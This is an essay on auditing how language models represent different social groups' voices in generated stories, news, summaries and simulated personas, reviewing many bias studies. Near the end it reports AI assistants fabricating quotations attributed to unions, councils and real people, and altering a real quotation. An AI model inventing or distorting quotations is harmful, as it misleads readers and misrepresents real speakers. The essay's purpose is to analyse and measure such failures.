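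When the models did specify a gender, it was nearly always male, though leaving gender out would seem a reasonable way to avoid bias. Leaving it out would also make speech harder to audit, because if a fox with no gender has most of the dialogue, a comparison of male and female speakers omits that dialogue, just as Dorn and colleagues' program omitted speakers whose names it couldn't classify.

*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) also deals with children's stories but varies the gender of the child the story is for. The researchers generated five stories for each combination of 16 models, 12 kinds of narrator, 35 countries and two genders, or 67,200 in all. They looked at which roles, activities and traits the stories emphasise for girls and for boys. The same stories would be well suited to counting who speaks, if the analysis also recorded the characters' genders.

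Other studies found that models wrote about women more often than men. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) asked ChatGPT 30 times per profession for a story about a day in the life of someone in that job. She used equal numbers of stereotypically male and female professions. Of the 2,102 stories, 66% had a woman as the main character.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) extends this to ten models and 106 occupations, with 75 stories for each combination. The models favoured women overall but still followed stereotypes about which jobs women do. Training that puts more women in stories can therefore leave in place the associations it was probably meant to weaken. The researchers inferred gender from names, partly because some stories were in the first person and had no "he" or "she" for the main character. An auditor who relied on pronouns would miss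 these stories, where the main character has the most voice.

Stereotypes in a prompt can even make generated stories more balanced between men and women. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) added character traits that psychologists associate with men or women, and measured each gender's contribution with lists of 7,307 male and 6,948 female words. Adding traits reduced the imbalance. Stories from R1-7B, a small model, came out nearly balanced, but the researchers suspect this was a side effect of the model being the worst at following the prompts. Equal numbers of gendered words also don't mean that men and women speak equally often. In "He told her that she had lost her flat and her deposit", four of the five gendered words refer to the woman, but only the man speaks.

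The share of queer characters has varied just as much between studies. Fewer than 3% of the romantic couples in *Laissez-Faire Harms* were not heterosexual. Pohl, writing for the University of California, describes an experiment in which models wrote stories about humans and their creations. A quarter of the stories by newer models such as ChatGPT 4 included same-sex love interests. ChatGPT 4 was also one of the five models in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, so newer training can't be the whole explanation. The type of story probably matters a lot, because a fantasy about falling in love with an invention leaves more room for unusual couples than a 100-word story about who pays for dinner.

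### Generated news

The two main studies of generated news reached different conclusions, and both used models that are now old. Fang and colleagues (2024) had seven models write news articles and compared the output with articles from the *New York Times* and Reuters. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) summarises their result as substantial gender and racial bias, including discrimination against women and Black people.

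Nah, Luo, Kim and colleagues compared CNN and Fox News transcripts on abortion and immigration with GPT-2 text on the same topics. According to the University of Florida's *Beyond the Byline*, they trained the model on 500 articles for each combination of topic and network and generated the same number. The generated articles contained less gender and racial bias than the human ones, particularly on immigration. They also stuck more closely to the main topic, while the human articles covered more themes and perspectives. That might explain some of the difference in bias, since an article with fewer perspectives has fewer chances to describe anybody unfairly. Leaving out the tenants' perspective, for example, would be a poor way to reduce bias in an article about an eviction.

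Neither study appears to have counted how often each group was quoted. The GPT-2 study used coreference analysis, which is also needed to count speakers, but used it alongside dictionaries and topic models to look for gender and racial bias.

More recent evidence comes from newsrooms where journalists use language models as assistants. The University of British Columbia describes a study of 1,073,742 articles from 111 South Korean news outlets. Articles with disclosed or detected help from a language model came out faster than others about the same events but cited fewer sources. The model may not be the cause, since reporters in a hurry may both use a model and make fewer phone calls. Van Dijk's account of deadlines suggests that they would stop calling tenants before housing officers, because only the officers have a press office. Checking this would require counting the missing sources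 by group.

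## What happens when models summarise or credit what real people said?

Omissions are easier to judge in a summary than in an eviction report the model invents, because the auditor can read what the model was given. Suppose the council holds a hearing about Marsh Lane, at which Irene Maddox, Robin Sousa and three officials speak, and a model summarises the transcript. If the summary mentions only the officials, the auditor can see from the transcript that Maddox and Sousa were left out, and what they said.

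The transcript also lets an auditor tell why a group is missing from a summary. The council is responsible if it invited no tenants, but if tenants spoke, the model left them out. Omission isn't an error in itself, since every summary has to leave things out. The auditor still has to compare groups over many summaries, but no longer has to guess how much each group would have said.

### Who wrote this quotation?

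The simplest case is a short quotation by one author. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on AttriBench, a collection of quotations of 5 to 30 words. One part has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among White men, White women, Black men and Black women. The other has 7,656, divided equally among White, Black, Latino and Asian authors.

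Models recognise famous authors more often, so a fair comparison needs authors of similar fame. In the source collection of quotations, White men typically had about three times as many Google results as Black women. Berman and colleagues therefore used Google results to match each author from the smallest group with a similarly famous author from each of the other groups. They took the same number of quotations from each matched author. Race and gender labels came from the database Wikidata or, where it had none, from two language models that agreed. A check of 200 authors found two with wrong labels.

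Each model received two kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asked who wrote a quote. The indirect prompt asked the model to "briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written", without asking it to name anyone. Answers were limited to one sentence. Berman and colleagues call it suppression when a model omits the author under the indirect prompt, though they don't claim that naming the author is always right.

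Even when asked directly, GPT-5.1 identified only 26.7% of the authors in the race and gender half, and it was about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Under the indirect prompt, it named nobody for 47.1% of quotations by White men, 60.3% by White women, 59.8% by Black men and 63.9% by Black women. White men had the lowest omission rate in all 11 models.

These figures depend on both whether a model can identify an author and whether it then names them. The author it names may also be the wrong one. Under the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 named somebody for about 42% of the quotations but the right author for only 13%, so roughly 70% of the names were wrong. White men's advantage may partly reflect the model guessing more often in their case.

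To remove the difference in knowledge, Berman and colleagues put the answer in the prompt by adding five quotations with their authors, always including the quotation in question. They then counted how often the model failed to give the correct name, whether it gave a wrong name or none. The first row below shows missing names without the added quotations, and the other rows show failures with them.

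| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no evidence | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1, author in the input | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, author in the input | 4.9% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, author in the input | 15.3% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, author in the input | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |

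GPT-5.1's gap almost disappears, and the remaining difference is well within chance because the test with evidence used only 300 quotations per group for this model. Missing knowledge therefore looks like a better explanation of the original gap than a tendency to leave out authors the model could have named. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a list of quotations with their authors also hints that authorship matters. A cleaner test would use only quotations whose author a model identifies when asked directly, and compare how often it names each group's authors when not asked.

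Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick failed significantly less often for White men than for every other group, even when the models were given the name. In the half with four racial groups, six models likewise favoured White authors over all other groups. The table adds GPT-5.1 for comparison.

| Author in the input | White | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.8% | 7.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
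| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 21.9% | 32.0% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 23.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.1% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 16.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.6% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.1% | 11.6% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 12.1% |

GPT-5.1 isn't among the six because its rates for White and Black authors were nearly equal. But it failed almost three times as often for Asian authors as for White ones, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large with 300 quotations per group. Its good result in the first table therefore applies only to Black and White authors.

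When Berman and colleagues added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the indirect prompt and kept the evidence, every model named nearly all the authors in every group. This makes it unlikely that the researchers' software failed to recognise some groups' names. The remaining gaps concern whether a model names authors without being asked.

I don't think the study shows that race itself causes this. The authors have similar fame, but their quotations may differ in subject. If more of the Black authors' quotations are about segregation, for example, a description of segregation might fill the single sentence and leave no room for a name. An auditor could test this with a group swap, attaching different invented authors to the same obscure quotation and checking whether the model leaves some of them out more often.

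### Twenty-five speeches in one summary

A debate summary has limited space for many speakers. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, each with about 25 speeches. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

To measure inclusion, the researchers gave each summary to another model, Qwen3, and asked it to reconstruct what a particular speaker had said. They then compared the reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary had dropped the speaker, Qwen3 had nothing to reconstruct, so the score was zero. If the summary had attributed the speaker's argument to someone else, the reconstruction would be wrong. Human annotators judged 96% of a sample of Qwen3's extractions accurate.

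The comparison uses BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. A single BERTScore for a whole summary does not reliably show who is missing. In the researchers' invented debate about buying doughnuts, a summary that left out one of the three speakers scored 0.71, while a paraphrase that included all three scored 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately ranked the paraphrase higher, but only slightly, at 0.56 against 0.51. A low score can therefore mean that the summary used different words, and comparisons between speakers are more informative than the scores themselves.

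Cunningham and colleagues modelled the expected score μ by when the person spoke:

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²

The table gives the scores that the published coefficients imply for two methods of summarising. A speech's position in the debate, *x*, runs from about 0 for the first speech to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4 the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311, so the expected score is 0.46 at the start of a debate and 0.17 halfway through.

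| Model | One step: start | One step: middle | One step: end | By theme: start | By theme: middle | By theme: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

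In the one-step method, the model reads the whole debate and summarises it. The Claude models favoured early speakers, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones, and GPT-5 came closest to treating everyone alike. The small models' summaries left out many of the people who spoke in the middle.

Speaking order isn't random, which complicates this result. A debate in the European Parliament normally opens with the member responsible for the report, the Commission and the main speakers for the political groups, so a good summary might well give these speakers more space. But the speakers' rank can't easily explain why some models favoured the opening speakers and others the closing ones.

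The simplest remedy, telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers, had no significant effect on the order bias in any of them. It also lowered GPT-5's scores throughout the debate, including from 0.42 to about 0.28 in the middle.

Summarising by theme worked better. The model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, including issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combines the entries under each heading and uses them to write the final summary. This reduced the differences between early, middle and late speakers in every model. A simpler version, which combined the individual summaries without grouping them by theme, made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favour the last speakers even more.

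The gain has a drawback that a measure of equality alone would not show. The Claude models represented people who spoke in the middle better, but represented those who spoke first less well. Gemma 3's summaries by theme were almost perfectly even, but mainly because they represented everyone badly, with every score around 0.1.

### Languages and parties

The models represented speakers less faithfully when there was less text online in their language. This gap was clearest in the Claude models, and summarising by theme mostly didn't help. Cunningham and colleagues expected the gap to disappear when the models read the Parliament's official English translations, but it didn't, which suggests that the models' understanding of the languages isn't the main cause. The translations may have lost something, especially as the Parliament often translated through a third language. The measure may also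 be at fault, because it always compared an English summary with the original speech, and embeddings work less well for smaller languages. Comparing the summary with the English translation as well would help separate these explanations.

Claude's summaries also represented left-of-centre parties more fully. Phi-4's did too, but this was measurable only when it summarised by theme, because its one-step summaries left out too many speakers from every party.

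Cunningham and colleagues used a distinction from Steen and Markert's *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) to find out what kind of loss this was. Inclusion bias means leaving out more of what one group said, and is measured here by BERTScore recall, which checks how much of the speech is preserved in the reconstruction. Hallucination bias means attributing more unsupported content to one group, and is measured by BERTScore precision, which checks how much of the reconstruction the speech supports. The parties differed mainly in recall, so the summaries omitted more of what the less favoured parties had said, and there was less sign that they distorted it.

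### Six tenants and two officials

When people repeat one another, it isn't obvious how much space a summary should give each side. The older standard, Proportional Representation, requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the input. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that repetition makes this standard misleading.

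Suppose that eight people write to the council about Marsh Lane. Six tenants all make the same point, that the boiler has been broken since January. One official writes that the tenants owe rent, and another that the hostel has rooms. Here are two possible summaries:

- Summary A has three sentences about the boiler, in different words, and one about the rent.
- Summary B has one sentence each about the boiler, the rent and the hostel.

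Tenants wrote 75% of the letters, and 75% of the sentences in summary A come from them, so it is proportional. But it includes the same point three times and leaves out the hostel. Summary B covers every point in the letters, but it looks biased against tenants because only a third of its sentences come from them.

Li and colleagues instead ask how many of the letters each sentence covers. A sentence covers a letter if it follows from what the letter says. In practice, a program splits the summary into simple statements and removes repetitions, and another estimates the probability that each document supports each statement. If *p*ₖ is the average coverage for documents from group *k*, *p* is the average for all documents, and there are *K* groups, then

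Equal Coverage = (1 / *K*) Σ |*p* − *p*ₖ|

A score of 0 means a summary is perfectly fair. In summary B, the boiler sentence covers all six tenants and the other two sentences cover none, so the tenants' average is 1/3. Each official is covered by one sentence in three, so the officials' average is also 1/3, and the score is 0. Summary A has only two statements once repetitions are removed. The tenants' average is 1/2, the officials' is 1/4 and the overall average is 7/16, which gives a score of 0.125.

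Equal Coverage applies to one summary at a time. Coverage Parity shows whether a model favours the same group again and again:

Coverage Parity = (1 / *K*) Σ |*c*ₖ|

Here *c*ₖ is the average difference, over all the summaries, between the coverage of a document from group *k* and the coverage of all the documents in its set. If one summary favours tenants by 0.1 and the next favours officials by 0.1, the differences cancel out and Coverage Parity is 0. If both favour officials by 0.1, Coverage Parity is 0.1. Equal Coverage is the same in both cases. The two measures differ in the same way as unsigned and signed differences in a group swap.

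Li and colleagues checked Equal Coverage against human judgement using 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which it disagreed with the older standard, Proportional Representation. Annotators agreed with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with Proportional Representation in 8. The researchers' own test found this difference significant, but a simple sign test gives a *p*-value of about 0.11, so the support is only modest. The instructions also asked annotators to list all the unique opinions before judging, which encourages them to ignore repetition, as Equal Coverage does.

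More basically, neither measure records who the summary presents as speaking, which limits their use in an audit of voice. The sentence "The boiler has been broken since January" covers all six tenants even if the summary never mentions a tenant. So does "Paul Ashby admitted that the boiler has been broken since January." A summary can therefore achieve perfect Equal Coverage while attributing every statement to an official. Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction would detect this, because it checks what the summary attributes to each speaker. The best audit would probably combine reconstruction with a coverage measure, since reconstruction alone doesn't show whether a missing speaker's point survived in someone else's words.

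Repetition isn't always redundant either. Six tenants reporting a broken boiler are better evidence than one, but summary B doesn't tell the council how many complained. Li and colleagues point out that a model can indicate how many with "most" or "a few", which takes hardly any space.

Of 13 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, most gave more coverage to negative than to positive product reviews. All 13 favoured left-leaning posts when summarising tweets, but most favoured right-leaning articles when summarising news, so the results don't show a general political preference.

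### Balanced news, unbalanced summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, looked more closely at political news. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 181 events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning publisher. They measured fairness in five ways:

- how many sentences have a neutral tone
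- how equally the summary represents left, centre and right
- how closely its political mix matches that of the articles
- how many of the named people, places and organisations it keeps
- whether its attitude to the most prominent names matches the articles'.

Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models are generally the fairest in their families, but this depends on how one combines the five measures. The largest Qwen model, for example, was the best in its family at representing the three positions equally and the worst at matching the mix of positions in the articles. The researchers judged the overall result partly by the area each model covered on a radar chart, and reordering the measures on the chart can change that area.

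When the input contained equal numbers of articles from each of the three political positions, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, compared with 33% for an even split. The summaries may have lost centrist content, but the classifier that assigned the political labels may also rarely label short texts as centrist. Running it on short extracts from the centrist articles would show how much of the gap comes from the classifier.

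Unlike the parliamentary study, this one found no significant effect of input order. The models had only about four articles to combine, rather than 25 speeches, and none of the five measures tracks whether each article is represented in the output.

The fourth measure comes closest to voice, because a person left out of a summary can't speak in it. The models kept only about 7% to 10% of the names. When Huang and colleagues prompted them for fairer summaries, all three model families kept an even smaller share. Asking a model to balance political perspectives may therefore leave fewer identifiable people in the summary. Nobody broke the lost names down by group, so it isn't clear whether tenants were dropped more often than ministers.

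### From political sides to social groups

Ideology and party are different from social group, so unequal treatment of parties shows that summaries can drop speakers unevenly, but not which social groups lose out. A left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper can both cover an eviction by quoting only officials, and a summary that balanced the two perfectly would still contain no tenant. Members of the European Parliament also hold the same office whatever their party, and all of them got to speak.

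*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked Americans about tariffs and how AI is changing their lives, and whether they thought their own view was a minority one. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority views less well than the rest. But a person can hold an unusual opinion on tariffs without belonging to a minority group, and it is somewhat reasonable for a short summary to put common views first.

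Steen and Markert tested gender and race in a design close to a group swap. They generated news articles, controlling the demographic details of the people mentioned, and had models summarise the articles. A person's gender made little difference to what the summaries included, but bias appeared in the hallucinations. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, but the result shows that counting only omissions can miss bias.

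Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, worked with real speech by members of different social groups. They had models summarise 154 interviews in which Black and White Americans told their life stories, speaking for about 3,000 words each. To find out whether summaries exaggerate or play down a person's emotions, they compared the frequency of certain kinds of words:

change = 2(*s* − *d*) / (|*s*| + |*d*|)

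Here *d* is the score for the interview and *s* is the average score for its summaries. If words for sadness make up 2% of an interview and 3% of its summaries, the change is 0.4. Subbiah and colleagues then compared these changes between groups, and separately tested whether telling the model the speaker's race and gender affected the themes it found. They report both race and gender bias, including stereotypes against men expressing emotion.

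Their examples show errors that counting speakers would not reveal, because each summary is entirely about the person who spoke. One man described doing well at school before family circumstances contributed to his addiction. A summary stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction, leaving out his explanation of how it began.

A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive encounters with White people. One model's summary turned this lack of contact into a "hatred for white people", a feeling the interviewee had not expressed. An auditor who counted mental states would record that summary as giving the speaker more inner life.

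## Does more quotation mean fairer treatment?

Suppose an audit finds that Portuguese workers get 20% of the quotations in a model's reports about a factory closure. Whether that is too few depends on what share they ought to have, and there are several reasonable answers. Extra quotations might not help them, because a model can write lines that no Portuguese worker would recognise or that add nothing to the report.

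### Four shares for one factory

An invented fish cannery in an English port is about to close, and 400 people will lose their jobs. Portuguese immigrants make up 10% of the town but 60% of the cannery's workers. The council holds a public meeting, in English and during the day shift. Twenty residents speak, four of them Portuguese. A model then writes a text about the closure with ten quotations from residents. Each standard gives a different answer to how many should come from Portuguese residents:

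| Standard | Portuguese quotations out of ten |
|---|---|
| Share of the population | 1 |
| Share of the people affected by the event | 6 |
| Share of the speakers in the source material | 2 |
| Equality under a group swap | As many as another group would get in the same position |

The group swap can't establish how many quotations a group should get, because it only compares two versions of a text. If the auditor replaces the Portuguese immigrants with Scots who moved there for the work, the Scots should get as many quotations as the Portuguese did, so a model that quotes only the mayor in both versions passes.

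The swap can also conflict with a deliberate correction. Suppose the model quotes the Portuguese six times instead of twice because a meeting in English kept many of them from speaking. It might not do the same for Scots, who would have had no trouble with the language. The swap would record this justified difference as bias.

A group's share of the people affected depends on who counts as affected. Perhaps another 600 people work for hauliers and shops that will lose the cannery's business, and 60 of them are Portuguese. Including them reduces the Portuguese share from 240 out of 400 to 300 out of 1,000, so the standard requires three quotations instead of six.

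For fiction, the group swap seems the best of the four. A short story has no source material, and no real person loses a job in it, so a writer can reasonably tell it all through one packer or through the owner's son. A reader could still object if Portuguese packers regularly got fewer words than Scottish packers in the same role. Population share is more useful for checking who appears at all across thousands of stories.

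News about the cannery's closure should start from the people affected. But a reporter still has to ask the owner, who is one person among hundreds, why it is closing. The standard therefore works better for dividing quotations among the workers than between workers and management.

A summary of the meeting should follow its source. Two Portuguese quotations out of ten would be accurate, but six would misrepresent who spoke. If the minutes record that most of the workers were on shift, the summary should include that. A speaker count also needs adjusting when people repeat each other, the problem Equal Coverage addresses.

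### Why a generated quotation is not testimony

"I heard about it from the bus driver," says a packer at the cannery. If she said this to a reporter, her statement is evidence that the company didn't tell its staff. The reporter can ask her when this happened, the company can dispute her account, and she can complain if the newspaper misquotes her.

If a model invented the packer, the same sentence is not evidence of any of this. The model generated it from patterns in the training text and from the prompt, and neither contains anything about how this company told its workers. The sentence might be true, but nobody who was there has vouched for it. That is harmless in a short story, but not in news or when a company asks a model to answer a survey in place of its customers.

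In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how closely language models' answers resemble those of real people. They instructed models to speak from the perspective of someone living in America with one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. They also recruited 3,200 people, some of whom answered as members of a group (in-group answers) while others imitated a group to which they did not belong (out-group imitations).

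The nine questions included what it is like to have a particular identity in American society and what the speaker thinks about immigration. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from each source for each identity and removed explicit identity words from them. For one of their six measures, they turned every answer into an embedding and found the distance from each model answer to the nearest in-group answer and to the nearest imitation. The other measures used word overlap, average distances or multiple-choice versions of the answers.

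The models were Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, all run in July and August 2023. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the imitations. Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons for the first question and 48 for the two political questions together.

| Identity | What it is like to have this identity | Political opinions |
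|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political questions, models also resembled the imitations more in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. There was little sign of the problem when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. All six measures used the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be.

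For example, when answering a question about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imitating a blind person might well begin with that, but a blind person has no obvious reason to bring up blindness when asked about border policy.

The highest figure in the table is for White people, so the problem isn't limited to marginalised groups. Wang and colleagues suspect that it arises when outsiders write most of the text that mentions an identity. White people seldom mention being White, for instance, though other people may mention it. Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so a model learns what "a non-binary person" is like partly from text by people who aren't non-binary.

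The models' answers also varied less than people's, for nearly every model, group and measure. In 100 answers, the two GPT models tended to use only three of the five multiple-choice options. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, models often wrote complaints about people ignoring their pronouns. One human participant instead described using both "he" and "they" and called the matter a bit complicated.

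Wang and colleagues expect these faults to persist in newer models that learn from the same kind of web text. Their prediction doesn't cover some departures from standard training, such as new data that links text to its writers' identities. Later studies have found related problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that the answers of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less in meaning than those of other groups and contained more words that marked them out as a group. Up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' self-descriptions and biographies were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

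*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study of Bangladesh, found that people's own answers scored higher than the models' on a scale that includes credibility and empathy. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found that simulated posts by disabled people were unrealistically positive, while careers and entertainment came up disproportionately in posts by people without disabilities. These results make it likely that the problem continued in models released after 2023. But they concern variety, credibility and topics, so they don't show whether newer models still sound more like outsiders than members of a group.

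### Writing in a group's dialect

A model could also make an invented speaker sound more like a member of a group by using the group's dialect. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, checked how well three models use African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar that is spoken mostly by Black Americans. In "He be doing too much", for example, "be" means that he does it habitually.

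Each model generated 1,000 interviews in which an African American man or woman from a particular city tells their life story. Dunlap and McCoy compared these with 272 real interviews with AAVE speakers, using a program to count seven grammatical features. The table shows how often four of them occur per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Example | People | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
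| Ain't | I ain't doing all that | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Habitual "be" | He be doing too much | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Perfective "done" | I done lost my wallet | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", probably the best-known of these features, and underused the other three. GPT-4o-mini hardly used "ain't", but it left out "is" and "are", as in "Your mama a weight-lifter", nearly twice as often as the real speakers did.

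Not all of these gaps are evidence that the models write the dialect badly. The published interview prompt specifies an African American speaker and a natural, conversational style, but not AAVE, which many African Americans don't speak. A second prompt specified tweets in AAVE, and the results were more mixed. GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" about twice as often as it appeared in the human tweets, and Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often.

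Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews from each model. The speakers in these generated interviews often grew up poor, with one parent and violence nearby, and escaped through basketball or the army. Some also talked about pride in Black history or mentoring younger people. The researchers did not count how often the real interviewees told such stories, so their reading can't show how far the models exaggerated. The generated interviews had a more positive tone than the real ones, especially GPT-4o-mini's. Anyone relying on sentiment scores would therefore have rated the stereotyped stories as kinder to their speakers than the real interviewees' own accounts.

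Even skilful imitation may be unwelcome. For *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 speakers of African American English (another name for the dialect) and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details such as the colour of someone's watch. One simulated assistant offered suggestions in standard American English, and another used the participant's own way of speaking. GPT-4 had written the phrases, and the researchers kept only those that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the intended style.

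The speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard assistant (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations). They also trusted it more, found it less frustrating and clearly preferred it. The speakers of Queer slang had no significant preference. They felt more socially connected to the slang-using assistant but found it more frustrating. Basoah and colleagues write in their abstract that both groups relied more on the standard assistant, but the difference for Queer slang was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

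Some participants enjoyed having the assistant imitate their dialect, including one who liked "being called diva". Others thought it mocked them, or disliked hearing a machine use the dialect, especially if its programmers weren't Black. These results are a reason not to assume that adding dialect is an improvement, although readers might welcome a story character who talks as they do, because a character isn't imitating the user.

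### When the count misleads

A model can give a group plenty of speech by making its members villains, as the forger of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* did. For example, a story might have João, a Portuguese foreman, explain to his brother at length how he will burn down the cannery for money. The auditor should also record each speaker's role in the plot and calculate what share of each group's words comes from characters whom the story blames. A single Portuguese arsonist isn't evidence of bias, since stories need villains. But if the share is 40% for Portuguese characters and 10% for Scottish ones over hundreds of swapped stories, the extra speech doesn't mean fairer treatment.

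Other speakers are harmless and included only for show. A writer quoted in *Fabula* (2026), a study of a writing assistant, asked a model to make a character Muslim, and the model changed only the name, to a generic Muslim one. The same can happen with speech, as when a report spends nine sentences on the owner's plans and then quotes Maria Silva, a packer, saying only "It is a sad day." To catch this, an annotator can delete the quotation and check whether the text loses a fact, a reason or a decision. In a story, the annotator can also check whether anybody responds to the speaker. Sojib and colleagues make a similar point about older characters, whom a model can portray positively and still leave unable to solve their own problems.

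A third group may speak at length, but only about being Portuguese or being poor. The topic divergence that Ghosal and colleagues used doesn't reveal which group has the narrower range, but an auditor can find out by calculating the entropy of each group's topics:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the group's quotations about topic *i*. Suppose that Scottish workers speak equally often about pay, the law, the owner's decisions and hardship. Their entropy is 2, the maximum for four topics. If 85% of the Portuguese workers' quotations concern hardship and 5% concern each of the others, theirs is about 0.85. The auditor should compare people in the same scene, because a report on a hardship fund will naturally contain a lot about hardship.

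A missing name can also mislead an auditor, because it may be there to protect the speaker. A packer whose visa depends on her job, for example, might speak to a reporter only if the newspaper leaves out her name. An audit that rewards names would penalise the newspaper for protecting her. The auditor can record whether the text explains why a speaker is unnamed, and count only the unexplained cases when comparing groups.

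The worst case is a factual text that quotes words nobody said. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, they rated 12% as having significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. The journalists tested the free versions from May and June 2025, and current ones may do better or worse.

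One question was about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. Perplexity's answer included quotations, attributed to the workers' union and the city council, that the journalists couldn't find anywhere. It also altered a real quotation from the union's leader, replacing "savage pay cuts" with "drastic pay reductions". In a count of quotations by group, both sides would have appeared well represented.

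Professional writers have published such quotations too. In February 2026, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted an article because an AI tool had fabricated quotations from a real person. The site fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, admits that 26 quotations in his book were faulty despite five rounds of editing.

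The second measure here is the share of quotations that match a source word for word and name the right speaker. Someone also has to check that the speaker exists, because a real article can accurately quote an invented person. Waugh (2026) reports one such case in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*. Global News' *AI 'journalists' start to appear in Canada* describes another persona, which posed as an Inuk journalist in Nunavut. An audit of bylines could have counted that persona as an Inuit voice.

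### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Wang and colleagues tested two small changes to how people use a model. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants, though they still differed. This didn't work for Black men with Llama 2, and it helped less with White identities. They also raised the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At 1.4, GPT-4's text became nonsense, yet by every measure of meaning it still varied less than people's answers.

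Supplying what real people said is a better starting point for factual text. This reduces the need for invention but doesn't prevent it. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three tools a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok's legal disputes. About 40% of the outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini contained at least one unsupported statement, compared with 13% from NotebookLM, a Google tool for working with a user's own documents.

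A minority of the errors were invented names or numbers. The tools often added unsupported descriptions of sources or turned somebody's opinion into a general statement. In the cannery report, a packer's claim that the owner had ignored safety warnings might become a statement that the warnings were ignored, and readers would no longer know that it was one person's claim.

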